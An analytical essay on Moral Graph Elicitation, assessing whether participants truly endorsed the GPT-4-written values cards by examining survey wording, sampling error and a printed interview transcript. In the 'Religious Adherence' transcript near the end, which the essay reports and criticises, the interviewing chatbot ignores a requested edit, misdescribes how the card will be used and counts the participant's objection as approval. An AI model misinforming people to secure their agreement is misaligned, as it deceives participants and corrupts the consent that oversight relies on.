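# Do people endorse the values cards a language model writes for them? The evidence from Moral Graph Elicitation

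## The study, the interview and the values card

Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE) is a procedure for finding out which values the public thinks should guide a chatbot's answers. An interviewing chatbot talks with each participant about a contentious question, then drafts a "values card", a short text meant to state one thing the participant cares about. The participant can accept the card or ask for changes. Participants then judge which values are wiser than others, and software combines those judgments into a network called the moral graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit, devised the procedure and tried it in 2023 on about 500 Americans. GPT-4, OpenAI's large language model, conducted the interviews and wrote the cards. About nine in ten participants later said they felt well represented.

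Those participants agreed with text that a language model had written about them. How much their agreement reveals about their values depends on what the interview asked of them, what the card contained, and how the Institute defines a value, which differs somewhat from the usual meaning.

### Who ran the study, and why

OpenAI paid for the work. Its call for proposals, *Democratic inputs to AI* (25 May 2023), offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications, and a committee of its employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose the ten winners, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024).

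The Meaning Alignment Institute's entry was then called Democratic Fine-Tuning. Joe Edelman and Oliver Klingefjord set out the design in August 2023 in the Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*. In September the Institute invited readers to join an "OpenAI-backed experiment", and on 24 October it published first results in *OpenAI x DFT*. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) gives the fullest account and calls the procedure Moral Graph Elicitation. Ryan Lowe was a researcher at OpenAI during most of the work.

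The people who designed the procedure also ran the trial and reported the outcome, with money from a company that might one day use the result. That is normal for the first trial of a new method, and the Institute released its code and data. It still matters wherever the authors could choose between a flattering reading of a number and a plainer one.

The Meaning Alignment Institute wanted a single fine-tuned model (an existing model with further training on top) that Republicans, Democrats and eventually people of all cultures could regard as wise. The alternative it feared, described in its design post, was a crowd of partisan models, each tuned to rile up one side and beat the others. Training a shared model takes what Klingefjord and colleagues call an alignment target, a data structure that engineers can turn into a training objective. They want the target to be fine-grained, generalizable,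 scalable, robust, legitimate and auditable. Participants' agreement to their cards matters most for legitimacy, which on their definition requires that the people a model affects recognise and endorse the values behind it.

The 2023 trial produced an alignment target but trained no model. Klingefjord's *Wise AI* later raised $5,550 on the funding site Manifund towards the next step, fine-tuning an open-source model.

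### What counts as a value

When asked for their values, many people give an abstract noun such as "justice" or "family", or a position such as "pro-life". Klingefjord and colleagues think that neither gives a chatbot much guidance. They make a similar complaint about Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier exercise in which members of the public proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. Its shared "values" included that the AI should be fun and that it should not give advice. Some of these look like policies and some like vague hopes, and two people who vote for the same statement may want different things from it.

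The paper's definition of a value starts from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who thought of values as a language for comparing options, in which one option might be noble and another mundane. A value in this sense is a criterion that someone uses in choosing and that is not merely instrumental. In the paper's example, someone who wants to reconnect with a dear friend looks for a restaurant that is open and that allows the intimacy they value in a friendship. Both are criteria, but only intimacy counts as a value, because opening hours have no bearing on anything the diner wants to uphold or cherish.

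Klingefjord and colleagues define values in terms of attention so that a chatbot can write them down. An "attentional policy" is a criterion that a person pays attention to when making a choice. It is "constitutive" if the person considers attending to it part of living well. A value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. For example, one honest person might watch for doubts about the evidence behind a claim, another for ways the listener might misread the words, and a third for a bodily sense that the words are true to what they feel. An ordinary survey would group all three under "honesty", but the Institute counts them as separate values.

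The idea of a constitutive policy goes back to Edelman (2021), *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, which compares a driver who watches the road to avoid crashing, an employee who speaks carefully because the boss fires anyone imprecise, and a person who opens up to a friend about a struggle. The driver and the employee have made judgments about cause and effect. The person who opened up finds the friendship stronger and concludes that honesty is part of the kind of friendship they want to have. One of Edelman's tests for telling these judgments apart is whether the person would let a clone act in their place. The driver would gladly let a clone watch the road, but the person confiding in a friend would want to have the conversation themselves. Edelman calls values that pass such tests "sources of meaning". These are ways of acting that feel right and meaningful in the doing, and that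 a person would keep up even if the practical benefits came some other way.

"Abortion is murder" does not fit this definition. Klingefjord and colleagues call such slogans ideological, meaning that they aim to justify one social order or political arrangement over another. When a participant offers one, the interviewing chatbot should ask about choices the participant has made and what they paid attention to at the time. Klingefjord and colleagues list some of the criteria that participants arrived at beside the positions these might replace. A criterion about helping the person find people in her life with more wisdom and experience might replace the rule of following a religious leader's word. Another, about encouraging her to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda, might replace "pro-choice". The two camps seem much more likely to tolerate each other's criteria than each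 other's slogans.

The translation loses something, though. A person who says that abortion is murder may be making a claim about the act itself, one that holds for everyone regardless of what they attend to. Edelman acknowledged this limit in 2021, when he set aside the everyday sense of "values" that covers visions of what is right for everyone and wrote that constitutive policies have little to do with it. In a footnote to the results post, the Meaning Alignment Institute concedes that a rule does not always have a value beneath it, and that the chatbot then tends to find something else that matters to the participant. Someone could wholeheartedly endorse such a card even though it leaves out the conviction they arrived with.

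The Meaning Alignment Institute intended the interview to move people from some convictions to the motives behind them. Its design post gives "white supremacy" as an example of a "bad value", which under the Institute's definition is not a value at all. The interview should lead a person who voices it to a relatable motive, such as protecting their community, that they "can reflectively endorse". This may well be good for training a chatbot, but it also means that people who agree to a card are agreeing to what remains after the procedure has filtered out a large class of moral and political beliefs.

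### From the first question to the survey

The median session lasted 15 minutes. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, each participant began by picking one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT, all chosen to be divisive. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old son behave when he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. In the third, a user asks for a description of the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

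The chatbot then asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its response. The participant's own life came up only in the follow-up questions, for which GPT-4 had instructions to use one or more of four strategies. It usually began with similar choices, asking what the participant pays attention to when choosing by the value they seem to be describing. If the participant replied with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask about the underlying good that the rule is meant to enable. If the participant could not answer, it might turn to personal history and ask whether they had ever lived by this value, or one like it, and what they paid attention to then. If no such story came to mind, it could turn to role models and ask what someone the participant admires for embodying the value would pay attention to.

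Klingefjord and colleagues think people need this help because they are not used to talking about their values as attentional policies. They report that with it, 97% of participants got as far as a values card, including people who started from a slogan. But the help also makes the result harder to interpret, because if hardly anyone thinks in attentional policies beforehand, a participant reading the finished card is judging a translation of their views into a form they had never used.

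After gathering a set of policies, the chatbot was instructed to check that they were constitutive for the participant, and a separate prompt turned them into a card. If the system judged that an earlier participant's card stated the same value, it showed that card instead. The participant read the card in the chat, and the chatbot asked whether it was accurate and what changes they would suggest. They could keep revising it until they were satisfied.

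Each participant then saw other people's cards, some from interviews about the same question and some about the other two, and selected those they thought would be wise to apply to the question they had picked. The software chose these cards by taking the 12 most popular and the 12 newest, ranking them by how close they were to the participant's own value, and keeping the top six. Participants selected cards written for their own question 38.2% of the time and cards written for a different question 38.3% of the time.

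Klingefjord and colleagues take these nearly equal figures, both about 38%, as evidence that values generalise from one situation to another. The figures are equally consistent with the cards being vague. If a card from an interview about the Capitol riot works equally well for a girl considering an abortion, it may be too general to say much about either situation, and many people could accept such a card as their own. The ranking step makes the comparison harder to interpret, because it favoured cards that already resembled the participant's own and so probably kept participants from seeing the most out-of-place ones.

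Participants next read three transition stories, short first-person accounts written by GPT-4 in which a fictional person used to live by one value and now lives by another. They said whether this person had become wiser, answering yes, no or not sure. In the paper's printed example, the narrator used to push through routines in the name of discipline and felt exhausted. Then a casual conversation with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy research, and the narrator concluded that curiosity works better. Klingefjord and colleagues wrote their prompts so that each change would look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants were judging a case that GPT-4 had already argued for one side. The researchers acknowledge that more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway a participant.

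The session closed with a short survey about the experience, and that survey is where the figure of nine in ten comes from.

### What is on a card

The discipline story drew on a card titled "Inspiring Discipline". A one-sentence summary below the title says that ChatGPT should "inspire and instill discipline". The rest is a list of four attentional policies, or things to attend to, each opening with a word or phrase in capitals: examples of discipline that might inspire the user, role models who embody it, strategies for instilling it, and the sense of achievement that disciplined action brings. Every card has a title, a summary and a list of attentional policies, and the whole card takes perhaps ten seconds to read.

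The Institute gives the policies much more weight than the other parts of the card. In *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, a short talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Klingefjord (2024) said that the list of policies was the important part and that the audience could ignore the title and the description, which he called "generated, not super important". The software also compares the policies, and leaves out the title and the summary, when it searches for cards that may state the same value.

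Participants had no such guidance. They saw the whole card, and the chatbot asked them about it as a whole. A parent who believes in discipline could say yes because of the title, after only glancing at the list, and the record would look the same as if they had weighed all four lines. The list is the part of the card that applies the Institute's theory, so if people were mostly agreeing to titles, they were endorsing the kind of one-word value that the cards were supposed to replace.

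The specimen is also ambiguous about whose value it states. It is written as instructions to ChatGPT, and "the user" in its list is whoever is talking to ChatGPT. A participant might think that a chatbot should inspire discipline in other people's children without ever having lived by that value. Klingefjord and colleagues touch on this in their limitations. They ask people which values they themselves would use in responding, but a language model will use those values, and the best values for a machine may differ from the best for a person. They mention therapy as an example.

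### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues combine the accepted cards and the votes on stories into a moral graph, *G* = (*S*, *C*, *U*, *V*, *E*). *S* contains the scenarios, here the three questions, and *C* the contexts, short phrases such as "When advising someone in distress". *U* is the set of participants and *V* the set of values cards, after the system has merged duplicates. *E* contains the edges, arrows which record that participants judged one card wiser than another in a given context. By their definition, value A is wiser than value B in a context if a person who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there, for instance because A makes clear what was important about B or balances it with something else that matters. The procedure takes scenarios and participants and produces contexts, cards and edges; the trial produced 85 cards and 100 edges. They pick the winning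 cards with PageRank, an algorithm first designed for ranking web pages, which lets support accumulate along a chain of arrows. If one participant finds A wiser than B and another finds D wiser than A, the vote for A also counts in favour of D.

### What a "yes" could mean

A parent who picked the homework question might say yes to the card "Inspiring Discipline" and mean only that it is acceptable. Nothing on it offends her, and she would not mind if ChatGPT followed it. She could say the same about a sensible card from a stranger's interview. She might instead make the stronger claim that the card is accurate, meaning that it names what she herself attends to when her son will not work and leaves out nothing that matters more to her. Her yes would be stronger still if she would stand by it on reflection, for example after a few weeks in which she had heard the case for other cards and seen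 how a chatbot that follows hers talks to parents.

In the transcript that Klingefjord and colleagues print, the chatbot asks two questions in one sentence, whether the card reflects what the participant values and whether it reflects what they would like ChatGPT to pay attention to. A participant could honestly answer yes to one and no to the other. But the request uses the word "accurately", so a careful participant would probably have understood that it was about more than whether the card was acceptable.

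An interviewer could check whether a yes is accurate, and Edelman described how in 2021. Someone who claims a policy of being vulnerable with others should be able to recall recent openings for it, some taken and some not, and should also know where it has no place, such as when giving a stranger directions. MGE borrows part of this method, since the chatbot can ask for personal stories, but it asks for them before it drafts the card, as raw material. In the session that Klingefjord and colleagues describe, participants are not asked to test the finished card against a fresh memory or to pick it out from among other people's similar cards. Edelman warned that information of this kind is much harder to verify than information about preferences.

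A 15-minute session leaves little time for reflection. In its summary of the grant programme, OpenAI reported that many of the ten teams found public opinion changing frequently, even from day to day. It did not name those teams, and values may well be steadier than opinions about rules for a chatbot. The Meaning Alignment Institute suggests that what its chatbot elicits is more likely to matter to people "in a timeless way". Testing whether that is true of the cards would require interviewing the same people again some weeks later.

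Participants in the trial also had not seen a model use the cards. The Meaning Alignment Institute wrote in its results post that people who endorsed the cards might not endorse a model trained on them, and that satisfaction would probably fall once moral graphs had real consequences. It planned to generate replies from the cards and make sure participants thought the replies reflected the values they had meant. When the paper came out in 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues were still fine-tuning a model on a newer, larger graph and did not know whether people would prefer to use it.

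## What participants said in the survey afterwards

In the closing survey, participants rated the experience from 1 to 5, and Klingefjord and colleagues counted a 4 or 5 as agreement. They quote one survey question word for word in their running text and paraphrase the others. The table gives a question's exact wording where they print it and their paraphrase where they don't.

| Figure | What participants did or answered | Scale | Group | Source |
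|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Got as far as a values card; a completion count with no question behind it | None | Participants in the trial | Klingefjord and colleagues |
| 89.1% | "felt well represented by the process"; probably the question "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" | 1 to 5 | Survey respondents | Klingefjord and colleagues |
| 89% | Whether their value ended up in a fair position in the moral graph (paraphrase) | "Agreed"; no scale given | Participants who saw their own card and two neighbours | Klingefjord and colleagues |
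| 71% | Whether the process clarified their thinking (paraphrase) | No scale given | Survey respondents | Meaning Alignment Institute |
| 70.3% | Whether they learned something about the values of others (paraphrase) | 1 to 5 | Survey respondents | Klingefjord and colleagues |
| 75.2% | Whether they gained respect for the other participants (paraphrase) | 1 to 5 | Survey respondents | Klingefjord and colleagues |

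The 97% is the share of interviews that produced a card, whether or not the participant liked it, so it is not an endorsement rate.

The 89.1% figure comes from the abstract, and Klingefjord and colleagues do not repeat it when they discuss their results. It most probably belongs to the question about values "submitted and voted for", the only survey question on representation that they quote. They also write, in the caption to their chart of survey results, that participants believe their submitted values capture what they care about. Linking the figure to that question is still an inference, and what follows about the figure's wording depends on it.

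### One question about several cards

The question covers both the card GPT-4 wrote for the participant, which was the one value they submitted, and the other people's cards they voted for. At a selection rate of about 38%, the average participant picked two or three of the six cards they were shown (6 × 0.38 is about 2.3). Some may also have been thinking of their votes on the transition stories.

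A participant deciding between a 3 and a 4 therefore had perhaps three or four cards to consider, and had freely chosen all but one of them. For example, a parent's own card might be about discipline and miss patience, which matters more to her. If she selected a card about patience from the six, she could honestly answer that the values she submitted and voted for express what she cares about, even though her own card did not.

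The joined question could also understate endorsement, because someone with an excellent card of their own might have given a low rating after finding little they liked among the six. That seems less common, since participants could leave a card unselected if they did not like it. The question therefore probably overstates how many people endorsed their own card, but the published figures don't show by how much.

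Klingefjord and colleagues tend to mention only half of the question when they interpret the answers. They write that participants overwhelmingly agreed that "the values they articulated" expressed what they care about, and in a caption they present the same answers as showing how well represented people felt "by their values card". The abstract uses broader wording, saying that participants felt well represented "by the process". Someone could feel well represented by a process that let them express themselves at length and offered plenty of good cards, and still think their own card was mediocre.

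The word "express" also sets a low standard, because a card can express something a person cares about and leave out most of the rest. The researchers set a stricter standard for their software, which was supposed to merge two cards only if a participant with one card would feel that the other "fully" captured what they care about. When the researchers checked these merged cards, they did ask about the card alone, and 95% of participants felt that it represented them well. For cards that GPT-4 wrote from scratch, participants' answers in the chat are the closest thing to a separate judgment of the card.

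Klingefjord and colleagues suspected that critics would expect ideological participants to see the interview as a dishonest attempt to convert them. To test this, they had a language model rate each person's opening message from 1 to 5 for ideology, looking for political slogans, strong judgements about other people's lives and attempts to persuade the reader. They sorted the messages into three groups (not, slightly and very ideological) and compared the groups' average answers to the joined question. They found no correlation between how ideological the messages were and how participants answered.

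This is somewhat reassuring, because if the chatbot had routinely talked people out of their convictions against their will, resentment should have shown up in the most ideological group. But about nine in ten people agreed overall, which left little room for the averages to differ. All three groups presumably also included people who tend to give agreeable answers to surveys, so the result would look much the same whether the cards suited everyone or most people were being polite.

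### Three claims from one 89%

Klingefjord and colleagues also showed participants their own value beside two neighbours from the final moral graph, one that other people had voted wiser and one they had voted less wise. They asked whether the participant's value had ended up in a fair position, and 89% agreed that it had.

The abstract restates this result as 89% of participants who "thought the final moral graph was fair", even if their own value did not win. The graph has 85 cards, but each participant judged only the position of their own card, after seeing it with two others. A participant could be satisfied with that position and have no opinion on the 82 cards not shown, or on whether PageRank is a good way to pick winners.

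In an appendix on ideological rhetoric, Klingefjord and colleagues make a much stronger version of this claim. They write that they asked people with a "less wise" value whether they endorsed the winning, wiser value over their own, and that in 89% of cases they did. They cite the section with the fairness question as the source.

Suppose the parent who values discipline learns that other participants judged "Igniting Curiosity" wiser than "Inspiring Discipline". She understands that people voted and most disagreed with her, so she calls her card's position fair, but she still puts discipline first at home. Political scientists call it losers' consent when people accept a result they voted against because they think the procedure was proper. Her answer counts towards the 89%, but she has not endorsed putting curiosity ahead of discipline or expressed an opinion on how the graph handles abortion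 or the Capitol riot.

The two sections also describe different groups, since the 89% is a share of participants in the results section but a share of those whose value lost to another in the appendix. People whose card came out on top could easily call its position fair, and they had no wiser value to endorse. It is also unclear how the question worked for people whose card was at the top or bottom of its branch, since such a card lacks either a wiser or a less wise neighbour. With only 100 arrows among 85 cards, a fair number of cards were probably in that position.

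Edelman used another wording on X, where he wrote that 89% "even agree the winning values were fair", as quoted in DailyAI's *New study attempts to align AI with crowdsourced human values* (2024). But the wiser card a participant saw was not necessarily a winner, because a third card may have been judged wiser than that one.

These differences matter because Klingefjord and colleagues base two arguments on the boldest version. In the appendix, they present it as a second safeguard against ideology, because people who arrived with a slogan were impressed by their own card and then by the winning one. When they discuss superintelligence, they argue that participants "retroactively endorsed" values that others considered wiser, and that weaker judges may therefore be able to evaluate a stronger system's moral reasoning. Both arguments require participants to have recognised another value as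 better than their own, but the fairness question did not ask whether they had. The votes on transition stories are more relevant, although there participants judged a change of mind in a fictional person, not in themselves.

Many of these participants saw a ranking in which strangers had placed another value above theirs, and few of them objected when asked about fairness. That is a good sign for a procedure meant to produce one shared model. It has little bearing on whether GPT-4 wrote their cards accurately, because someone can think a slightly wrong card was ranked in the right place.

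### Learning, respect and trust

The figures on learning and respect describe how participants responded to other people's values. Klingefjord and colleagues present them as a benefit that their procedure shares with deliberative democracy, in which people learn from one another before they decide. But the participants read cards and stories that GPT-4 had written, whereas members of a citizens' assembly hear each other speak. If a card misstated the value of the person it was written for, a reader could have learned something false and still reported that they "learned something about the values of others".

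The reported gain in respect has a similar weakness. Participants were responding to GPT-4's portrayals of people, written after interviews designed to get past slogans to something relatable, so a gain is unsurprising. The gain also suggests that the cards are appealing and hard to dislike. This makes people's agreement with their own cards less informative, because most people would gladly accept a description of themselves that strangers admire.

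In the summary of its 2023 post, the Meaning Alignment Institute reports that 75% of participants "gained substantial respect for those across the political divide". Later in the post, it describes the question more plainly, as whether people gained respect for other participants when they saw those participants' values. The cards do not mention the author's party, so readers would have had to guess which side each card came from. Some of the respect must have gone to people on the reader's own side.

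The Meaning Alignment Institute also asked participants whether they would trust the process to create a wise version of ChatGPT, and whether they thought their own contribution would find its way into that version. It reports that both Republicans and Democrats said yes to the first question and "probably" to the second, but gives no percentages in its text. It is especially proud of the answers to the second question, because it thinks voting would fail such a test. The post has no survey of voters for comparison, and participants had no trained model to check for their contribution.

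### Whether the cards improved on people's own words

The Meaning Alignment Institute made its strongest claim about the cards early in the same post, where it wrote that people endorsed them as representing what they care about "even more than their prior responses". If participants did think so, this would be some of the best evidence in the trial, because they would have judged GPT-4's account of their values to be better than their own.

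Testing the claim would require asking participants whether their opening message or the finished card comes closer to what they care about. Neither the post nor the paper reports such a question. The survey questions they describe cover the values people submitted and voted for, the clarity they gained, what they learned, their respect for others, their trust in the process and what happened to their contribution. A high rating for the card can't replace the comparison, because the same person might have rated their first answer just as highly.

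The closest finding is that 71% of participants called the process clarifying. The Meaning Alignment Institute explains this as people leaving with a better idea of what is important to them than they had at the start. But this measures a change in participants' understanding, and fifteen minutes of questions about their own choices could improve that a good deal even if the card at the end were flat. Reading other people's cards might help too.

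Although 89.1% of participants agreed that the values expressed what they care about, 71% agreed that the process had clarified their thinking. If the same people answered both questions, at least 18% of them agreed with the first statement but not the second. The card may have put into writing something these people already knew, which would be a good result. The answers of those who did feel that their thinking had become clearer are harder to interpret, because the value they endorsed may be one they had always held but never put into words, or one that took shape during the interview.

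Directly comparing the card with the opening message would also have problems. The opening message answered a different question, namely what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. People typed it without preparation, whereas the card is tidy and complete, so some participants would prefer the card for its polish. Researchers could reduce this advantage by having GPT-4 tidy up the opening message without interpreting it, and by hiding which text came from the interview.

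### How far sampling error goes

A survey of 500 people will miss the true figure for the population by a few points through chance alone. If all 500 answered, and if they were a random sample, the usual 95% interval around 89.1% is

$$0.891 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.891 \times 0.109}{500}} \approx 0.891 \pm 0.027$$

or roughly 86.4% to 91.8%. On this reckoning chance does not threaten the finding that a large majority agreed.

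However, the number of answers cannot have been exactly 500 unless the researchers weighted them. With 500 unweighted answers, every percentage would be a multiple of 0.2, which rules out both 89.1% and the 70.3% who learned about others' values. This barely affects the interval for the 89.1% figure, which would still run from about 86% to 92% with only 400 answers.

The 89.1% may not describe everyone in the trial. If the survey covered only the 97% of participants who reached a card (485 of 500 people), then 89.1% of them is 432 people, or 86.4% of everyone in the trial. Participants who gave up before the survey could lower the share further, and the sampling formula doesn't account for them.

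The formula also doesn't account for any distortion caused by the question or the interview before it. It estimates how much the result would vary if the Institute repeated the same survey with new samples from the same population, and each sample would answer the same joined question straight after the same interview. With 5,000 participants, the interval would narrow to about 88.2% to 90.0%, but it would overstate the cards' accuracy just as much if many people were agreeing to cards that missed their value.

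Suppose, for illustration, that everyone with an accurate card says yes, and so do half of those with an inaccurate card. An agreement rate of 89.1% would then mean that only about 78% of the cards were accurate, well below the bottom of the sampling interval. The one-half is an assumption, and the true rate of false acceptance might be much lower or higher. But a plausible rate of false acceptance can easily produce an error several times larger than the error from surveying only 500 people.

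The assumption of a random sample is doubtful too. The researchers recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid study participants, and matched the US population on age, sex and political affiliation, but the sample may still have differed from the population in other ways. In its review of the ten grant projects, OpenAI reported that some teams, which it did not name, found people recruited online to be more optimistic about AI, and that this optimism went with greater support and enthusiasm for how AI models behave. If the same was true here, some of the agreement may have come from goodwill towards AI.

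### A few minutes after the interview

Participants answered the survey minutes after talking to the chatbot, so they still remembered what was on their card. But they had also just spent a quarter of an hour on the exercise, during which the chatbot asked about their lives and thanked them for their answers. The comments that the Meaning Alignment Institute chose to print are warm. One participant was "honored to be part of this process", and another was "happy to help improve ChatGPT". People in that mood may rate everything about the session generously, including the card.

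Some experimental evidence suggests that an interview can produce part of this warmth. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), a study of what makes people accept group decisions as legitimate, an interview raised participants' sense of having felt heard, with an estimated effect of 0.51 (90% interval 0.25 to 0.76). Its estimated effect on trust was 0.19 (−0.11 to 0.50), so the interview may not have affected trust. The study also tested a visualisation, which had a larger estimated effect on trust (0.71) than on feeling heard (0.29).

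The interview in that study was not MGE, and feeling heard is different from finding a card accurate. But Klingefjord and colleagues describe their main figure, 89.1%, as the share of participants who "felt well represented by the process", which is close to "felt heard". Some of that 89.1% could come from having had a patient listener. A researcher could test how much by giving every participant the same interview and then showing some of them, chosen at random, a card written for somebody else. If those participants also reported feeling well represented, participants' own cards would explain little of the 89.1%.

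The fairness question may have been asked at a different time from the others, because it relied on the final moral graph, which did not exist until the last participants had voted. The researchers must either have gone back to earlier participants or shown them the graph as it stood at the time. If they went back, the people who replied may have been those who had enjoyed the session most, and Klingefjord and colleagues do not report how many replied.

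Participants also gave all these answers before anyone had used a model trained on the cards. Klingefjord and colleagues note that they did not measure whether people think an appropriate group was consulted, or what the public thinks of how models trained on the graph behave and of the social effects. A participant who reads "role models who embody discipline" on a card has to imagine what ChatGPT would do with it. She might expect it to mention an athlete her son admires, and then find that the trained model lectures him. In his final report on Manifund, where he had raised money for the fine-tuning work, Klingefjord writes that other sources completed the funding and refers readers to the Institute's newsletter for progress. The report contains no ratings from people who had tried such a model.

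## How objections and revisions were handled in the interview

Participants could object to their card in the chat before they rated anything in the survey. Objections could be better evidence than ratings, because someone who rejects a first draft, explains what is wrong with it and then accepts a second has clearly read the card and was willing to say no.

Klingefjord and colleagues write that participants could keep editing the card until they were satisfied, and then moved to the next step. The Meaning Alignment Institute gave the same rule in its results post. "Editing" seems to have meant asking the chatbot for a change. In the one chat that Klingefjord and colleagues print in full, the participant comments on the card and the chatbot determines how to handle the comment.

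The chatbot has a good deal of discretion when a participant asks for a change. It can write a new card, explain why the old one is fine, or thank the participant and move on. Participants, who are paid for the task, also have an incentive to approve the card because saying yes is the quickest way to the next step.

### How many people asked for changes

The Institute's posts and the paper report how many participants got as far as a card and how people rated the experience, but not how many asked for changes, how many rounds of revision followed or how much the text changed.

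To count revisions, a researcher would need the chats and every draft of each card in order, not just the finished cards and votes. These records may exist. OpenAI (2023) set up a public repository where the ten grant teams shared their code, with a folder for Democratic Fine-Tuning. The Meaning Alignment Institute says its own repository contains an export of the moral graph and details of how the software generates it, but its description of the export does not mention drafts.

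If 30% of participants had asked for changes, and most of them had then accepted a draft with different attentional policies, that would show that ordinary participants read the cards critically and felt free to reject them. It would also make the other 70%'s acceptance of their first draft more credible. If only 2% had asked for changes, the result would be much harder to interpret. GPT-4 might have written excellent cards, or participants might have skimmed them, accepted them out of politeness, or not noticed that the text differed from what they had said. Such differences go unnoticed in experiments on "choice blindness", where people defend choices they never made.

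It would help to know how large the changes were that participants wanted. A participant who wants a different word in the title has a smaller complaint than one who wants a policy replaced, because the policies are the part of the card that counts as the value in the Institute's theory. It would also help to know how many chats ended with an unresolved objection. Under the editing rule there should be none, but the only chat that Klingefjord and colleagues print in full ended with one.

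### The "Religious Adherence" transcript

The participant in that chat had picked the question from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A language model rated all the opening messages on that question for ideology, and the participant's scored highest. She wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred to God, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that an abortion would be murder.

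The chatbot asked for a personal story about a decision based on these values. She cited the commandment against killing and argued that God had never exempted babies from it. The chatbot asked again, this time about a difficult decision her faith had guided. She said that she had once thought she was pregnant, and that she would have had an abortion because she was in college and more concerned about herself.

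The chatbot then asked what she paid attention to when she looked back on that time. She said she had matured in her faith and changed her mind about being pro-choice. In her fifth answer, she said she now thinks about how others would feel instead of focusing only on herself. She remembered how scared and worried she had been, and that she had not fully considered the outcome of her actions. In her sixth, she said the Bible tells Christians what to do in just about any circumstance. In her seventh, she agreed that consulting it makes her more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values.

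The participant began with a slogan, but within a few messages she had described a frightening time in her life and what she would look out for now. GPT-4 could have used this to write a card about helping a frightened person slow down, think about everyone the decision affects and follow it through to its outcome. Many people who disagree with her about abortion could accept a card like that.

Her card was titled "Religious Adherence", and its summary was that ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs. Its policies were situations in which those beliefs shape the user's decisions, feelings of "loyalty and blessing" that come from keeping to religious principles, actions in line with the beliefs, and the consequences of failing to keep to them. Other people's feelings were not on the card, although the chatbot had twice listed them among the things she attends to. She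 never used the words "loyalty" or "blessing" in her messages.

The chatbot told the participant that the card was about "your religious beliefs" and decisions that align with "your faith". But the card refers to "the user", meaning whoever is talking to ChatGPT, and she noticed the difference. She answered "Yes exactly", but added that this applied only if the person is a Christian. She explained that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to adhere to their faith would violate her own.

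The chatbot had just asked what changes she would suggest, and she had given a clear one that would have taken a few words to make. Instead of making the change, it told her that the card was specific to her personal values and "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users", and asked whether, knowing this, she would be satisfied with the card as it was.

She said no, because she could not encourage anyone to follow a false God. The chatbot replied that the purpose was to understand how her values might guide ChatGPT's interactions with her specifically, and asked whether the card was accurate for those interactions. She wrote, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, and the chat ended. Klingefjord and colleagues call the transcript complete, and it contains no revised card.

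Over these exchanges, the chatbot narrowed its question but did not change the card. At first it asked whether the card reflected what she valued and what she would like ChatGPT to pay attention to. By the end it was asking only about ChatGPT's conversations with her, but her answer was still about other people, her fellow Christians. Her position had not changed since she first saw the card, and the chatbot treated her third statement of it as acceptance.

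### Whether the chatbot's assurance was true

The chatbot's assurance misdescribed the study. The Institute wanted one model that people of all groups could consider wise. A card that wins in some context is meant to guide replies to anyone in that context, and the graph has no separate section for each participant. The chatbot's opening message had also asked her to help work out how ChatGPT should respond to a stranger's question. Klingefjord and colleagues mention separate personalised models only as one option when participants' votes form a cycle and produce no shared answer.

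The assurance also conflicted with the rest of the message, in which the chatbot said that ChatGPT would seek to respect and acknowledge the beliefs of users from other religions. That is roughly what the card prescribes for a Buddhist user, and she had just refused to support it.

Klingefjord and colleagues have a reasonable defence. The girl in the question is a Christian, so if ChatGPT applied the card only to her and people like her, it would meet the participant's condition, and the participant's yes would be unqualified. The moral graph can record such a condition because every arrow has a context, which could be "When the user is a Christian".

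However, a language model wrote the contexts from the questions, and the published procedure has no step for turning a participant's objection into a context, so her condition would have been lost. The Meaning Alignment Institute's example contexts, a user in distress and a user with a decision to make, cover people of every religion. Participants who had picked one of the other two questions could also select cards from the abortion interviews.

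GPT-4 may have improvised the assurance or followed an instruction. Either way, the chatbot had told her twice that the card concerned only her before she gave her final approval. That approval can't count towards the legitimacy of the graph, even if the card described her perfectly, because the chatbot had misinformed her about what the card was for.

### What the researchers made of the case

Klingefjord and colleagues present this chat as a success. In their appendix on ideological rhetoric, they write that the process gathered the participant's constitutive attentional policies and that the resulting value was already "a substantial reduction in ideology". They add that her value ended up in a branch of the graph about religiosity. Under the winning card in that branch, "Faith-anchored personal growth", ChatGPT should consider how each person relates to their own faith and how much their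 conscience matters. They do not mention her objection when discussing the case.

The claim about her policies is half right, because the chat brought out several things she attends to but most of them never reached the card. Her reliance on the Bible is the closest match between her answers and the card, but it is doubtful that this counts as constitutive. The chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible helps her feel confident in her decisions, and she said it does. That confidence is a benefit, and the paper defines a policy that someone follows only for its benefits as instrumental. She may well also think that reading scripture is part of living well, but the chatbot did not ask.

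The card is less ideological than her opening message, because helping people keep to their religion does much less to justify one social order over another than calling abortion murder. But the participant's own views had not softened. After seeing the card, she wrote that other religions are false and that Jesus is the only way to the Father, and she rejected the card's equal treatment of all religions. "Faith-anchored personal growth" seems even further from her position, since it relies on each person's conscience, whereas she wanted people to follow the Bible. Klingefjord and colleagues say that ideological participants, too, overwhelmingly thought such winning values deserved their place, but they do not report what this participant thought of the winning value in her branch.

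The paper deserves credit for printing the whole chat, because nobody outside the project could make these criticisms otherwise. It also says that each winning value can be traced back to individual participants' input. That record would be most useful if it included what people said when they saw their cards. Someone who traced "Religious Adherence" back to this chat would find that a person who supposedly submitted it had said no when asked to accept it as it stood.

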